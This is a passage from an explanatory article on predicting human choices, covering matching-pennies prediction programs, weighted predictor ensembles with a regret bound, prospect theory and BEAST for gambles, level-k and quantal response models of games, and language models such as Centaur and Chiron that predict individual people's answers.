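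A longer context can reveal more complicated habits, but it also occurs less often. If each round has four possible descriptions (the player repeated or switched, and won or lost), there are 64 contexts of three rounds and 1,024 of five. In a 200-round game, a typical three-round context occurs about three times, and most five-round contexts never occur.

Breazu and colleagues dealt with this by varying the length of the context, the run of recent rounds that the program looks for earlier in the game. Their program starts with the last round alone and adds earlier rounds until it finds at most one match. It then predicts from the longest context after which the opponent had made one choice more often than the other. If there is none, it chooses at random. In 200-round games, it beat SEER by an average of 112.6 to 87.4 and Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3. Against Shannon's machine, it used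 three-round contexts most often and five-round contexts for only 12 of 2,000 predictions. The program usually beat people too, but the researchers had too few games to publish a score.

*Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) reports on physics experiments that needed unpredictable choices, which the physicists collected from the public through an online game. Players tried to enter zeros and ones that a program couldn't guess. The program looked back no more than three choices, to mimic the short memory of a human opponent.

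### Combining many predictors

Nobody knows in advance which predictor will work best against a particular opponent. One player favours heads, another alternates, and a third reacts to losses. A program can run a predictor for each pattern at once and give more weight to those that have predicted well so far.

In the standard method, every predictor starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the program multiplies the weight of every predictor that was wrong by e^(−η), where η (eta) is a small positive number that sets how fast the program learns. In the next round, it plays heads with a probability equal to the share of the total weight on predictors calling heads.

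This method comes with a guarantee that holds for any opponent, even one who knows exactly how the program works. With N predictors and T rounds, and with η set to √(8 ln N / T), the program's expected number of errors exceeds that of the best single predictor by at most

√((T/2) ln N).

This excess is called regret. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. If predictors with a share m of the total weight are wrong in a round, the program errs with probability m. The total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − m(1 − e^(−η)), which is never more than e^(−ηm + η²/8).
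2. The total starts at N. If M is the expected number of errors over the whole game, the final total is therefore at most N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8).
3. The final total can't be smaller than the weight of the best predictor, which is e^(−ηB) if that predictor made B errors.
4. Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The value of η given above makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

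With 16 predictors and 1,000 rounds, each error cuts a predictor's weight by about 14%, so a predictor that has made ten more errors than another has less than a quarter of its weight. The program can expect to make at most about 37 more errors than the best predictor. If the best predictor is right 60% of the time, the program can expect to be right at least 56.3% of the time and to win at least 126 coins. Following the best predictor from the start would have won 200 coins, but nobody could have known in advance which one it was.

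Adding predictors raises the limit only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from 16 to 32 predictors raises it from 37 errors to 42. Short games are a bigger problem, because over 100 rounds the limit is about 12 errors, enough to cancel the whole advantage of a predictor that is right 60% of the time. Programs usually do better than this worst case.

Satat's *Mind Reader*, a student project at MIT, combined 26 predictors in this way. Some looked for repeating patterns or a preference for one key, and others were modelled on Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines. Against a computer that chose at random, the program was wrong 50% of the time and no predictor came to dominate, as expected. Elliott's *Online MindReader Game Utilizing Weighted Hedging Trees* describes a version that anyone can play on the web and that collects the results for researchers.

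### Later programs against human players

Tian and colleagues based their program on the reasoning of Poe's schoolboy. They assumed that people reason at different levels. At the lowest level, players expect the opponent to repeat its last choice, and respond to that. At the next level, they expect an opponent who reasons at the lowest level, and so on. After four levels, the resulting choices start to repeat. At every level, a player either repeats their own last choice or switches, so the program mainly has to learn how each person moves between levels after a win and after a loss.

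Thirty volunteers each played the program in two games of 150 rounds. The program used its predictions in one game and chose at random in the other. The volunteers didn't know about this difference, and the order of the games varied. The predicting version beat 27 of the 30, while the random version's average score stayed close to zero.

A machine can beat 90% of people while predicting only slightly more than half of their choices, because a small advantage in each round adds up over a long game. Tian and colleagues show the winning margins only in charts, but a rough calculation suggests that, if everyone were equally predictable, predicting about 56% of choices correctly would be enough to finish ahead of nine in ten opponents over 150 rounds.

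*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that played against 52 students at Zhejiang University in China. Each student played 300 rounds for money. The program used several context predictors, the first looking back one round, the second two, and so on. It always followed whichever predictor had scored best over the last few rounds.

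| Version | Players | Average margin (wins minus losses) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 predictors, judged on the last 5 rounds | 41 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| 10 predictors, judged on the last 10 rounds | 11 | 35.6 | 21.2 |

The program beat more than 95% of the students. Its most one-sided game ended with 198 wins, 55 draws and 47 losses, and one student beat it by 4 points. If everyone had been equally predictable, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points. The much larger spread in the first group means some students were easier to predict than others.

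The average margin is about 0.12 points a round, roughly what a predictor that guessed right 56% of the time would score at matching pennies. Switching between predictors may have made the program worse. For the 11 students who faced ten predictors, Wang and colleagues calculated how each predictor would have scored alone. The one that looked back four rounds would have won by 47.7 points on average and done better than the full program against nine of the 11. Picking that predictor afterwards exaggerates its advantage, but switching could still have hurt, because ten rounds are too few to tell a good predictor from a lucky one. The weighting method described above avoids this problem by using the whole record.

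More recent research has tested language models as players, usually against bots with fixed habits instead of people. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent writes down guesses about its opponent's strategy in plain English and keeps those that predict the next moves well. It won 74–77% of rounds against most bots with simple habits, where chance is 33%. Without this procedure, GPT-4o beat chance against only one of the bots.

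By February 2026, the strongest language models were exploiting such bots better than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) attributes their advantage to more sophisticated models of the opponent. The opponents were bots, so this result doesn't show how many points a current language model could win from a person.

### How a player can fight back

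The safest defence is still to toss a coin, which holds any predictor to a hit rate of 50% on average. A list of random numbers works as well if the opponent can't see it and the player never reuses it. *Electronic mind reader* (2009), a blog post about Shannon's machine, describes feeding random numbers from a computer into an online version and ending with a score close to 50%.

A player who chooses by flipping a coin also gives up any chance of winning on average. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that randomising one's own moves is easy, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

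A more ambitious defence is to learn the machine's rule and exploit it. According to a passage in the same blog post, apparently from Shannon's memo, a player can beat his machine by at most three wins to one. To do this, the player repeats a response twice and then changes it just as the machine starts to rely on it.

The rule explains the ratio. Suppose that in some situation the player's last two responses were both to repeat. The machine predicts a third repeat, so the player switches and wins. The stored responses now differ, so the machine chooses at random the next time this situation comes up. The player switches again and has an even chance of winning. Now both stored responses are switches, so the player can repeat and be certain to win. The player thus alternates between a certain win and an even chance, and wins 75% of the time on average. Over 1,000 rounds, the player would gain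 500 coins.

To do this, the player has to remember the last two responses in each of the eight situations and work out after every round which situation has come up. This is reportedly extremely difficult to do mentally, though Shannon, who knew the rule, may have managed it.

People who don't know the rule would have to discover it by playing, and experiments suggest that few would. Cross and colleagues analysed data from 218 people who each played 300 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against one of seven bots. Each bot followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, so a player who worked out the pattern could win about 90% of rounds.

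| What the bot's move depended on | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| its own last move or the player's (four bots) | 58–67% |
| whether it had just won, lost or tied (two bots) | 40% and 41% |
| that result and how it had last changed its move (one bot) | 34%, no better than chance |

Shannon's machine has only 16 bits of memory, but it seems harder to work out than any of these. Its choice depends on two past results, on whether the player switched between them, and on how the player responded on two earlier occasions. It also often plays at random. A person can lose to it without seeing what it is doing.

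Thinking of the right pattern may be harder than using it. When Cross and colleagues gave their language-model agent a description of each bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. If people are similar, reading Shannon's memo would help them more than extra practice. But the agent is only a model of human players, and it failed against the seventh bot even with the description.

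Some people are probably better at this than others. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) used several tests to measure how well people who played rock, paper, scissors understand other minds. One test measured recursive thinking, the skill Poe gave his schoolboy, which is the ability to follow what one person believes about another person's beliefs. It was the only measure even moderately associated with how well people played.

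### What the predictor risks

A machine that bets on its predictions exposes itself to exploitation, and how much depends on how firmly it follows them. Suppose it follows its prediction with probability c and does the opposite the rest of the time. If its predictions are right with probability p, it earns an average of

(2c − 1)(2p − 1)

coins a round. Against an opponent who always knows the prediction and avoids it, the machine loses 2c − 1 coins a round. Adding randomness therefore reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

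Shannon's machine always follows its prediction when it makes one, which maximizes both its possible gain and its possible loss to a player who figures it out. SEER's three-to-one odds halve both. Tian and colleagues added randomness to make their program harder to figure out. It never favours a choice with a probability above about 95%, which gives up roughly a tenth of the possible gain. Poker programs face the same trade-off.

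The weighting method limits losses better than Shannon's machine does. Suppose one of the 16 predictors always says heads and another always says tails. In 1,000 rounds, one of them must be right at least 500 times. The program can then expect at most 537 errors against any opponent, and so a loss of at most 74 coins. The worst case for Shannon's machine is a loss of 500. The weighted program's worst average loss per round also shrinks as the game gets longer, so in a long game it can look for an opponent's habits at very little risk.

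### Do professional athletes mix better?

People in a laboratory have little practice at being unpredictable and not much to lose. Professional tennis players might be less predictable, because one who always served to the same side would soon lose matches. Serving, taking penalties and pitching all resemble matching pennies, because the opponent gains by guessing right. The options are rarely equally good, so the best mixture is seldom half and half. The theory still makes two testable predictions. Every option the player uses should succeed equally often, since otherwise the player should use the better one more, and each choice should be independent of earlier ones.

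Mark Walker and John Wooders tested minimax theory in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), using serves from ten important men's tennis matches. Serves to the left and to the right won points at similar rates, as the theory predicts. But the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random, as people also do when they make up coin flips.

Football players did better. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) examined 1,417 penalty kicks. Success rates were about equal for each side of the goal, and neither kickers nor goalkeepers showed a detectable pattern over time. But penalties are often weeks apart, which may make it easier to forget the last one. Each player also takes few of them, so a small bias could escape notice.

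In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt found such biases in larger data sets, of more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched between options too often. The researchers estimated that correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games in a 162-game season, a small edge but one that teams pay a great deal for.

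Skill seems to help. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders studied nearly half a million tennis serves in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023) and found that higher-ranked players came closer to the theory. It is less clear whether the skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional footballers played close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game, while students did not. Two years later, Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested professional poker players, bridge players and American soccer players in similar games and found little sign that their experience helped.

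## How well can models predict choices between gambles and in one-shot games?

SEER and its successors could predict a player's choices only after recording that player's earlier ones for a while. But people often face a gamble or game for the first time and choose only once. A model must then predict the choice from the problem itself (the prizes, odds and payoffs) and from records of what people did in other problems.

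### Prospect theory

Suppose a lottery ticket pays 100 francs with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value, the average payment over many such tickets, is 5 francs. Economists traditionally assumed that people maximise expected utility, in which the value of money follows a curve such as u(z) = z^α. If α is below 1, each extra franc is worth less than the one before, so a person would pay less than 5 francs for the ticket. Many people will pay more, and many of them also buy insurance against unlikely losses. It is hard to explain both choices with a single curve.

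Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices like these. In their theory, people value gains and losses instead of their total wealth, and they distort probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a later version of the theory, which gives a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise the value

w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂),

where v(z) = z^α for gains, v(z) = −(−z)^β for losses, and

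w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The function w turns each probability into a decision weight. A γ below 1 makes people overreact to small chances and underreact to changes in the middle of the range, while δ raises or lowers all the weights together. The economists fitted the formula to the sure-payment data described earlier, in which 179 students in Zurich had each priced 50 different lotteries. They found α = 1.024 and β = 0.975, so the students valued money almost at face value. The distortion was all in the probabilities, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525:

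| Stated probability | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 4% | 10% | 33% | 70% | 85% |

With these weights, the ticket is worth about 10 francs, twice its expected value. A 95% chance of 100 francs is worth only about 70. The same weights make people pay too much to escape a small risk of loss, and gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. (Prospect theory usually also makes losses count for more than equal gains. This version leaves that out, and none of the students' lotteries mixed gains with losses.)

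Predicting that everyone asks for the gamble's expected value gave a squared error of 103.81, and the best achievable error was 65.58. A model's completeness is the share of this possible reduction that it achieves. Expected utility reduced the error only to 99.67, so it is 11% complete. Prospect theory reduced it to 67.38, so it is 95% complete.

However, the lotteries were unusually simple, with only two possible outcomes each. Fudenberg and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the theory scored well only because its four adjustable parameters made it flexible.

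### A rival built on imagined draws

Prospect theory did much worse in the 2018 competition that Plonsky and colleagues organised. The competition used 270 problems, including 14 classic puzzles of decision research. Some problems hid the odds or let people see the results of earlier choices. After the competition, the researchers compared several theories on 48 new problems with stated odds and no feedback, the kind that prospect theory was designed for. Each score below is the number of people whose choices one would need to observe to predict as well as the theory does (its "equivalent number of observations").

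| Theory | Score alone | Score as an input to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with random errors | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory without errors | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Prospect theory without random errors predicts that everyone picks the option with the higher value. Real groups are rarely unanimous, so its predictions of a group's choices are about as accurate as a guess based on watching one person choose. When the theory allowed for random errors, matching its accuracy required watching seven times as many people.

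Ido Erev and colleagues developed BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) for an earlier competition in 2015. It values each option by adding an estimate of its expected value to the average result of a few imagined draws from it. Some draws follow the true odds, while others are biased, for instance by treating all outcomes as equally likely or by assuming the worst one.

A few draws will often miss a rare outcome. Suppose someone can choose between 10 francs for sure and a gamble that pays 11 francs nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. The sure payment has the slightly higher expected value, but five unbiased draws from the gamble all give 11 francs 59% of the time, which makes the gamble look better. So unbiased draws tend to make people neglect rare outcomes, whereas in prospect theory people give them too much weight. The biased draws can have the opposite effect, so BEAST can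 fit both kinds of behaviour.

The case for BEAST is not settled. Other researchers compared how well 58 published models predicted individual people's choices, and a version of prospect theory came first for gambles with only gains and for gambles that mixed gains and losses. The ranking seems to depend on which problems and people are used in the test.

### Adding machine learning

The 2018 competition is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed how little machine learning could do with only 210 problems to train on. The only one of the 20 submissions that used no behavioural theory finished 16th, with a score of 15.2. The winner scored 23.7 by feeding BEAST's predictions, and 13 features based on the same psychological ideas, into a standard machine-learning method. A variant of BEAST with no machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.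 The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to the theory.

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested whether machine learning only needed more examples to predict choices well. Their data set had about 13,000 choices between gambles, far more than any before it. Flexible neural networks trained on it predicted better than the classic theories. The researchers then used the networks to search for a better theory, and found one in which people value money and weight probabilities differently depending on the problem.

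Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found, in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful. On two large data sets, their combination of BEAST and machine learning, now called BEAST-GB, predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted behaviour in new experiments better than simply carrying over the results of old ones. Predicting behaviour in new experiments is hard because people's choices can shift with the way an experiment presents the problem.

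All these experiments state prizes and odds as numbers, which rarely happens in everyday life. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) therefore examines gambles described in words. Only about a thousand such problems were available for training, so in one approach the researchers first trained their models on 20,000 artificial numerical problems, using BEAST's predictions as the answers.

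### Three predictions for one game

In a game, the odds depend on what another person will do. Suppose Row chooses A or B while Column chooses C or D, and neither sees the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 20, 15 | 10, 10 |
| **Row picks B** | 10, 15 | 40, 10 |

Column gets 15 from C and 10 from D whatever Row does, so a rational Column picks C. Row's best reply to C is A. The game's only equilibrium is therefore (A, C), which predicts that every Row player picks A.

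Level-k models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Against a Column who chooses at random, Row earns 15 on average from A and 25 from B, so a level-1 Row picks B. A level-2 Row expects a level-1 Column to pick C, and so picks A.

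Quantal response adds mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Row picks A with probability

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the expected payoff (or utility) of an action, and η sets how reliably the player picks the better one. At η = 0, Row tosses a coin, and at very high values Row almost never errs. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players make mistakes in this way and each correctly anticipates how often the other does.

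At η = 0.1, Column picks C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, because C is worth 5 more to Column than D. Row's expected payoffs are then 16.2 from A and 21.3 from B. B is higher because it gives Row 40 when Column mistakenly picks D, which happens often enough to outweigh A's advantage when Column picks C. Quantal response therefore predicts that 38% of people will choose A, while equilibrium predicts 100% and level-1 reasoning predicts 0%. As η rises, quantal response moves closer to equilibrium, predicting 69% at η = 0.3 and over 99% at η = 1.

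Fudenberg and colleagues measured how completely such reasoning predicts choices in games with three actions per player. Their model mixes players of several levels, but its best prediction in every game was the level-1 action. In 359 games where no action was always worse than another, this prediction matched 51% of people's choices. Random guessing would match about a third, and a lookup table of each game's most popular action matched 59%, so the model was 68% complete. In the 175 games where the level-1 action was far better than the others against a random opponent, the model predicted 72% of choices correctly and was 97% complete.

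### Ninety thousand decisions

These games came mainly from earlier experiments or from a few hundred games that researchers had generated or designed. To cover a much wider range, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, generated 2,416 games with two actions per player, 17 times as many as the largest earlier collection of experiments. They recorded 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people in the United States, who each played 20 different games online, with a new opponent every time. Nobody saw any results until the end, so players couldn't learn from the results of earlier games. Each player was then paid a cent per point for one randomly chosen game, up to 50 cents.

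Zhu and colleagues used only games with at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. This excludes an important kind of game, such as matching pennies, in which players try to hide what they will do. Their results are therefore limited to how well people find a good action.

The researchers trained a neural network to take a game's eight payoffs and predict the share of people choosing each action. They used the network's accuracy as the ceiling for measuring completeness. The last column of the table gives the typical gap between the predicted and actual shares, calculated from the squared errors in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

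| Model | Completeness | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0% | 30 |
| Equilibrium | 22% | 40 |
| Level-1, with mistakes and risk aversion | 82% | 15 |
| Level-2, which adds beliefs about others' mistakes | 86% | 13 |
| Level-1, with mistakes that depend on the game | 91% | 12 |
| Mixed levels, with mistakes and beliefs that depend on the game | 97% | 10 |
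| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

Equilibrium predictions have larger errors than a constant guess of 50%, because they usually say that everybody will do the same thing. Their completeness score is positive only because it is based on correlation, which ignores the size of the errors. The best theory with fixed settings does far better, but its squared error is still about two and a half times the network's.

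The network has little room to improve. Each game had only about 39 decisions, so even a perfect forecast would miss the observed share by about 6.5 points through chance alone. By this rough calculation, chance accounts for more than half of the network's squared error.

### What makes a game hard

A network that turns eight payoffs into a probability is accurate, but it doesn't explain people's choices. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the formulas for level-k reasoning and quantal response, and used small networks only to set the formulas' parameters, such as η, separately for each game. This approach reached 97%. Most of the original theories' shortfall came from not accounting for people making more mistakes in some games than in others.

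In the level-2 version, the fitted η averaged 9.28 for people's own choices but only 1.09 for the choices they expected from others. The scale of η is arbitrary, but the gap means that people act as though their opponents were far more erratic than themselves.

To find out what causes the mistakes, the researchers related each game's η to its features. People were more reliable when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They were less reliable when payoffs varied widely, when the game took more steps of reasoning to solve, or when the two actions were hard to compare. One measure of that last difficulty is the average gap between Row's two payoffs across Column's choices, minus the gap between the two actions' average payoffs. It is zero when one action is at least as good as the other whatever Column chooses. In the example game it is 20 − 10 = 10, because A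 is better against C and B is better against D.

Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from these features. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players took longer over games that the index rated as complex and were less sure of their choices, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). The features also explain only about a third of the differences in η between games, so the network picks up sources of difficulty that nobody has identified yet. The models did better on the new games. The most flexible version of the theory, trained only on the first experiment, predicted the shares in the new games with an error of about 9 points, compared with 14 for the fixed level-1 theory.

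### Does a predictor have to reason about the other player?

A network might predict play without anything like level-k reasoning, by learning which payoffs attract people. Researchers couldn't settle this with GameNet (2016), the leading network before 2025. It had one part meant for simple, instinctive play and another for reasoning about opponents, but *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) proved that the instinctive part could also represent reasoning about opponents.

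They then built a network, ElementaryNet, that provably can't. It reduces the two payoffs in each cell to a single number, such as their sum or difference, before applying any more flexible layers. In the example game, the sums are 35 and 20 for A, and 25 and 50 for B. Row should pick A because Column always prefers C, and Row earns more from A than from B against C. The sums don't contain enough information to work out both facts. ElementaryNet averages several such reductions, but each feeds a separate calculation, so the network can't combine them to recover the missing information.

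D'Eon and colleagues tested the networks on 26,553 decisions in 366 games from 12 earlier studies. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a simple reasoning model with two adjustable numbers. When they added one level of quantal response, its performance became statistically indistinguishable from GameNet's. A second or third level made its predictions worse, possibly because the extra flexibility let it fit noise in the training data.

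So a model that predicts choices in these games well needs a step in which each player responds to what the other is likely to do, but one step is enough. This is consistent with the success of level-1 models elsewhere. The model's need for this step doesn't prove that people take it consciously.

### Repeated games that the network has never seen

When people play the same game many times, a predictor can also use their earlier moves. But the machines described in the previous section were built for a single game. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) tested whether patterns learned from some games would help predict play in another. They used 12 games with two actions per player, in which the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. People had played each game for 200 rounds. For each game, the researchers trained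 a network on the other 11, then had it predict the next move from both players' last 20 moves.

The best networks predicted 79.5% of moves correctly, with a log loss of 0.42. A player who always gave the best reply to the networks' predictions would have earned 87.5% as much as a player with perfect foresight, compared with 78.3% for one who knew exactly how often each opponent chose each action, but not when. Including the payoffs in the networks' input improved predictions based on only a few past moves, but not those based on more than 11.

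Much of this accuracy comes from players often making the same choice twice in a row. Predicting that a player would repeat their last choice was about as accurate as one of the weaker networks, which was right 74.5% of the time. In games with unequal payoffs, the equilibrium can call for one action much more often than the other, and then even a perfectly random player will often repeat a choice. So this repetition doesn't contradict the evidence that people switch too often when they make up coin flips. The best networks were about five percentage points more accurate than predicting repeats, because they used patterns that carry over between games. Researchers have since moved on to language models trained on many kinds of experiment at once, such as Centaur.

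### From shares to people

Kolumbus and Noti's networks predicted what a particular player would do next, while most of the other models predict the share of people who will choose each option. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind the 13,000-problem study, describes its target as the probability that a human decision-maker will choose each gamble, and it estimates that probability from the choices of many people.

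Someone who knew the exact share of people who would pick each action in every one of Zhu and colleagues' games could best predict a stranger's choice by guessing the more popular action. The shares were typically about 30 points away from 50%, so this guess would be right at most about 80% of the time, and possibly only two-thirds of the time, depending on how the shares were spread across games.

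Although prospect theory scored 95%, most of the prediction error remained because students priced the same lottery differently. Its typical error in predicting a student's stated price was 8.2, compared with 10.2 for the expected value and 8.1 for the lookup table.

An insurer who wants to know how many customers will buy a policy at a given price needs to predict only the share who will buy, because errors about individuals cancel out over thousands of sales. Someone bargaining with one customer can't average out those errors, and has to learn something about that customer to predict their choice more accurately.

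## How well can language models predict what a particular person will choose?

Records that could help predict one person's choices come in awkward forms, such as a list of past moves, a half-finished questionnaire or years of blog posts. A language model can use all of these because it accepts any text, while most of the models described so far accept only one kind of input.

### From next words to next choices

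A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To predict a person's choice, a researcher writes out what the person has done so far and the problem they now face, stopping just before the answer. If the text ends with "You choose machine", the model's forecast is the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B".

The easiest way to predict a person's choice with a language model is prompting, in which a researcher describes the person to an existing model and asks for the answer that person would give. But companies train their models to give helpful and correct answers, while people in experiments often give careless or biased ones.

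The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on recorded human choices. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the choices people made, which is the same as lowering its log loss.

### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it on 160 psychology experiments that they rewrote as text by hand. The experiments include about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks that involve gambling, memory, learning and planning. Each text contains one person's complete session, but they trained the model to predict only the person's responses, not the instructions.

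Binz and colleagues left Llama's own numbers alone and trained a small addition to each layer of the network. If a layer turns its input X into XW, the altered layer computes

XW + αXL₁L₂,

where W stays fixed, α sets the strength of the addition, and L₁ and L₂ are two thin tables of new numbers, in this case eight columns wide and eight rows deep. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, that means training 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Over the whole network the additions came to 0.15% of the model's size, and the training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

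The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its log loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a set of 14 specialised models, including prospect theory, each applied to the tasks it suits. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

Raising e to the power of minus the log loss turns these scores into typical probabilities (strictly, geometric means). Centaur typically gave a probability of 0.64 to what the person actually did, and the specialised models gave 0.57. A hit rate, the share of choices a model predicts correctly, is a different measure. If every choice were between two options and all were equally predictable, a log loss of 0.56 would correspond to a hit rate of 75%, and 0.44 to one of about 84%. But the experiments differ in their number of options, and a probability of 0.64 is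 a much better prediction when there are eight options than when there are two. The averages show that Centaur is the better predictor, but not how often it would be right in any particular task.

The comparison also somewhat favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody, so a model of gambling made the same predictions for a cautious person as for a reckless one. Centaur's input contains everything the person has done earlier in the session, so its predictions can reflect that person's habits. Specialised models of learning also use earlier choices, but with shared parameters they can't allow for one person learning faster than another. Learning a person's own habits can improve predictions a good deal, as it does with invented coin flips, so some of Centaur's lead may come from adapting to the individual, which a specialised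 model could also have done.

### Centaur on unfamiliar tasks

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments missing from its training data. One retold a planning game from the training data with magic carpets instead of spaceships and treasure. Another added a third option to a task in which people repeatedly choose between two sources of reward. The last used logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the researchers had deliberately kept all logical reasoning out of the training data. The table gives log loss, with the typical probability in brackets.

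| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| New story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| Third option added | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | – |

The second and third rows are good results for Centaur. Random guessing among three options gives a log loss of 1.10, so the specialised model, which reused its parameters from the two-option task, did little better than chance, while Centaur's performance did not drop. The last row is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the real admission test offers five answers per question, and random guessing among five gives a log loss of 1.61. If all the responses were to five-option questions, Centaur did no better than chance even after fine-tuning.

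Predicting the next choice from a person's real history is also easier than simulating a whole session from scratch. When researchers fed Centaur's own choices back into it, it still averaged 54.1 points in a two-option reward task, close to the human average of 52.8. In the planning game, its simulated players showed the same mix of strategies as real players, with some planning ahead, some repeating choices that had just been rewarded, and some in between.

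### Chiron

Centaur's only information about a person comes from the current task. Its training data don't systematically record age, personality or circumstances, which Binz and colleagues want to add. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) presents Chiron, which predicts a person's answer to a new question from whatever writing or questionnaire answers that person has already produced.

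In the basic training exercise, the model predicts some of a person's answers from the others. Blogs have no answers to hide, so the researchers used a language model to extract statements about each blogger's habits, interests and values. They held back a quarter of these statements and turned each one they held back into a multiple-choice question, such as whether the blogger prefers to spend weekends reading alone or playing team sports. The prediction training used about 1.07 million decisions from 25 domains, most of them questionnaires on personality, mood or values.

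Chiron also has to estimate psychological traits. After processing a person's record, the network holds a long list of numbers, h, that summarises it. Ye and colleagues subtract the average of such lists, so that what remains is how this person differs from most, and compare the result with a direction v that the network has learned for each of 109 traits:

trait score = a·cos(h − average, v) + b.

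Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. a and b fit the result to the trait's scale. The method also rescales the lists to a standard length. Training on traits and answers at the same time is meant to make the summary capture lasting features of the person rather than incidental wording. A third part of the training teaches the model to reproduce the spread of answers found in published experiments.

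In one demonstration, researchers took a short record of a person's routines and replaced three disorganised habits with orderly ones, one at a time. They asked Chiron and Qwen, the open model Chiron is built on, how much this person would enjoy a job maintaining employee records, on a scale from 1 to 5. As the habits changed, Chiron's expected answer rose steadily, from 2.26 to 2.87, 3.57 and finally 4.35. Qwen's answer stayed close to 1 until the third habit changed, then jumped to 4.96.

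In the main test, Chiron predicted 50.4% of people's hidden answers correctly, averaged over 29 domains. Three general models given the same records as prompts, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, predicted between 39.3% and 41.8% correctly. Chiron came first in 28 of the 29 domains.

Chiron is still wrong about half the time, and its lead over other models is much smaller in domains left out of its prediction training. It scored 52.2% in the 25 domains it had trained on, almost ten points ahead of the best rival. In the four domains that Ye and colleagues left out, it scored 39.1%, only two points ahead. Those four were also questionnaires, so they don't test whether training on questionnaires helps Chiron predict other choices, such as shopping or voting. Chiron's trait estimates are rough as well. When it estimated traits from people's writing, the correlation with their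 self-ratings averaged 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. The general models reached 0.32 to 0.35.

Accuracy is a harsh measure for this kind of question, since predicting 4 for someone who chose 5 counts as a complete miss. Like any hit rate, it should also be compared with the score from always guessing the most popular answer.

### Accurate guesses and realistic crowds

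*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the same tests, so Centaur can be compared with ordinary language models. Three of the tests use a 50-item personality questionnaire answered on a five-point scale. They differ in what information about the person the model receives.

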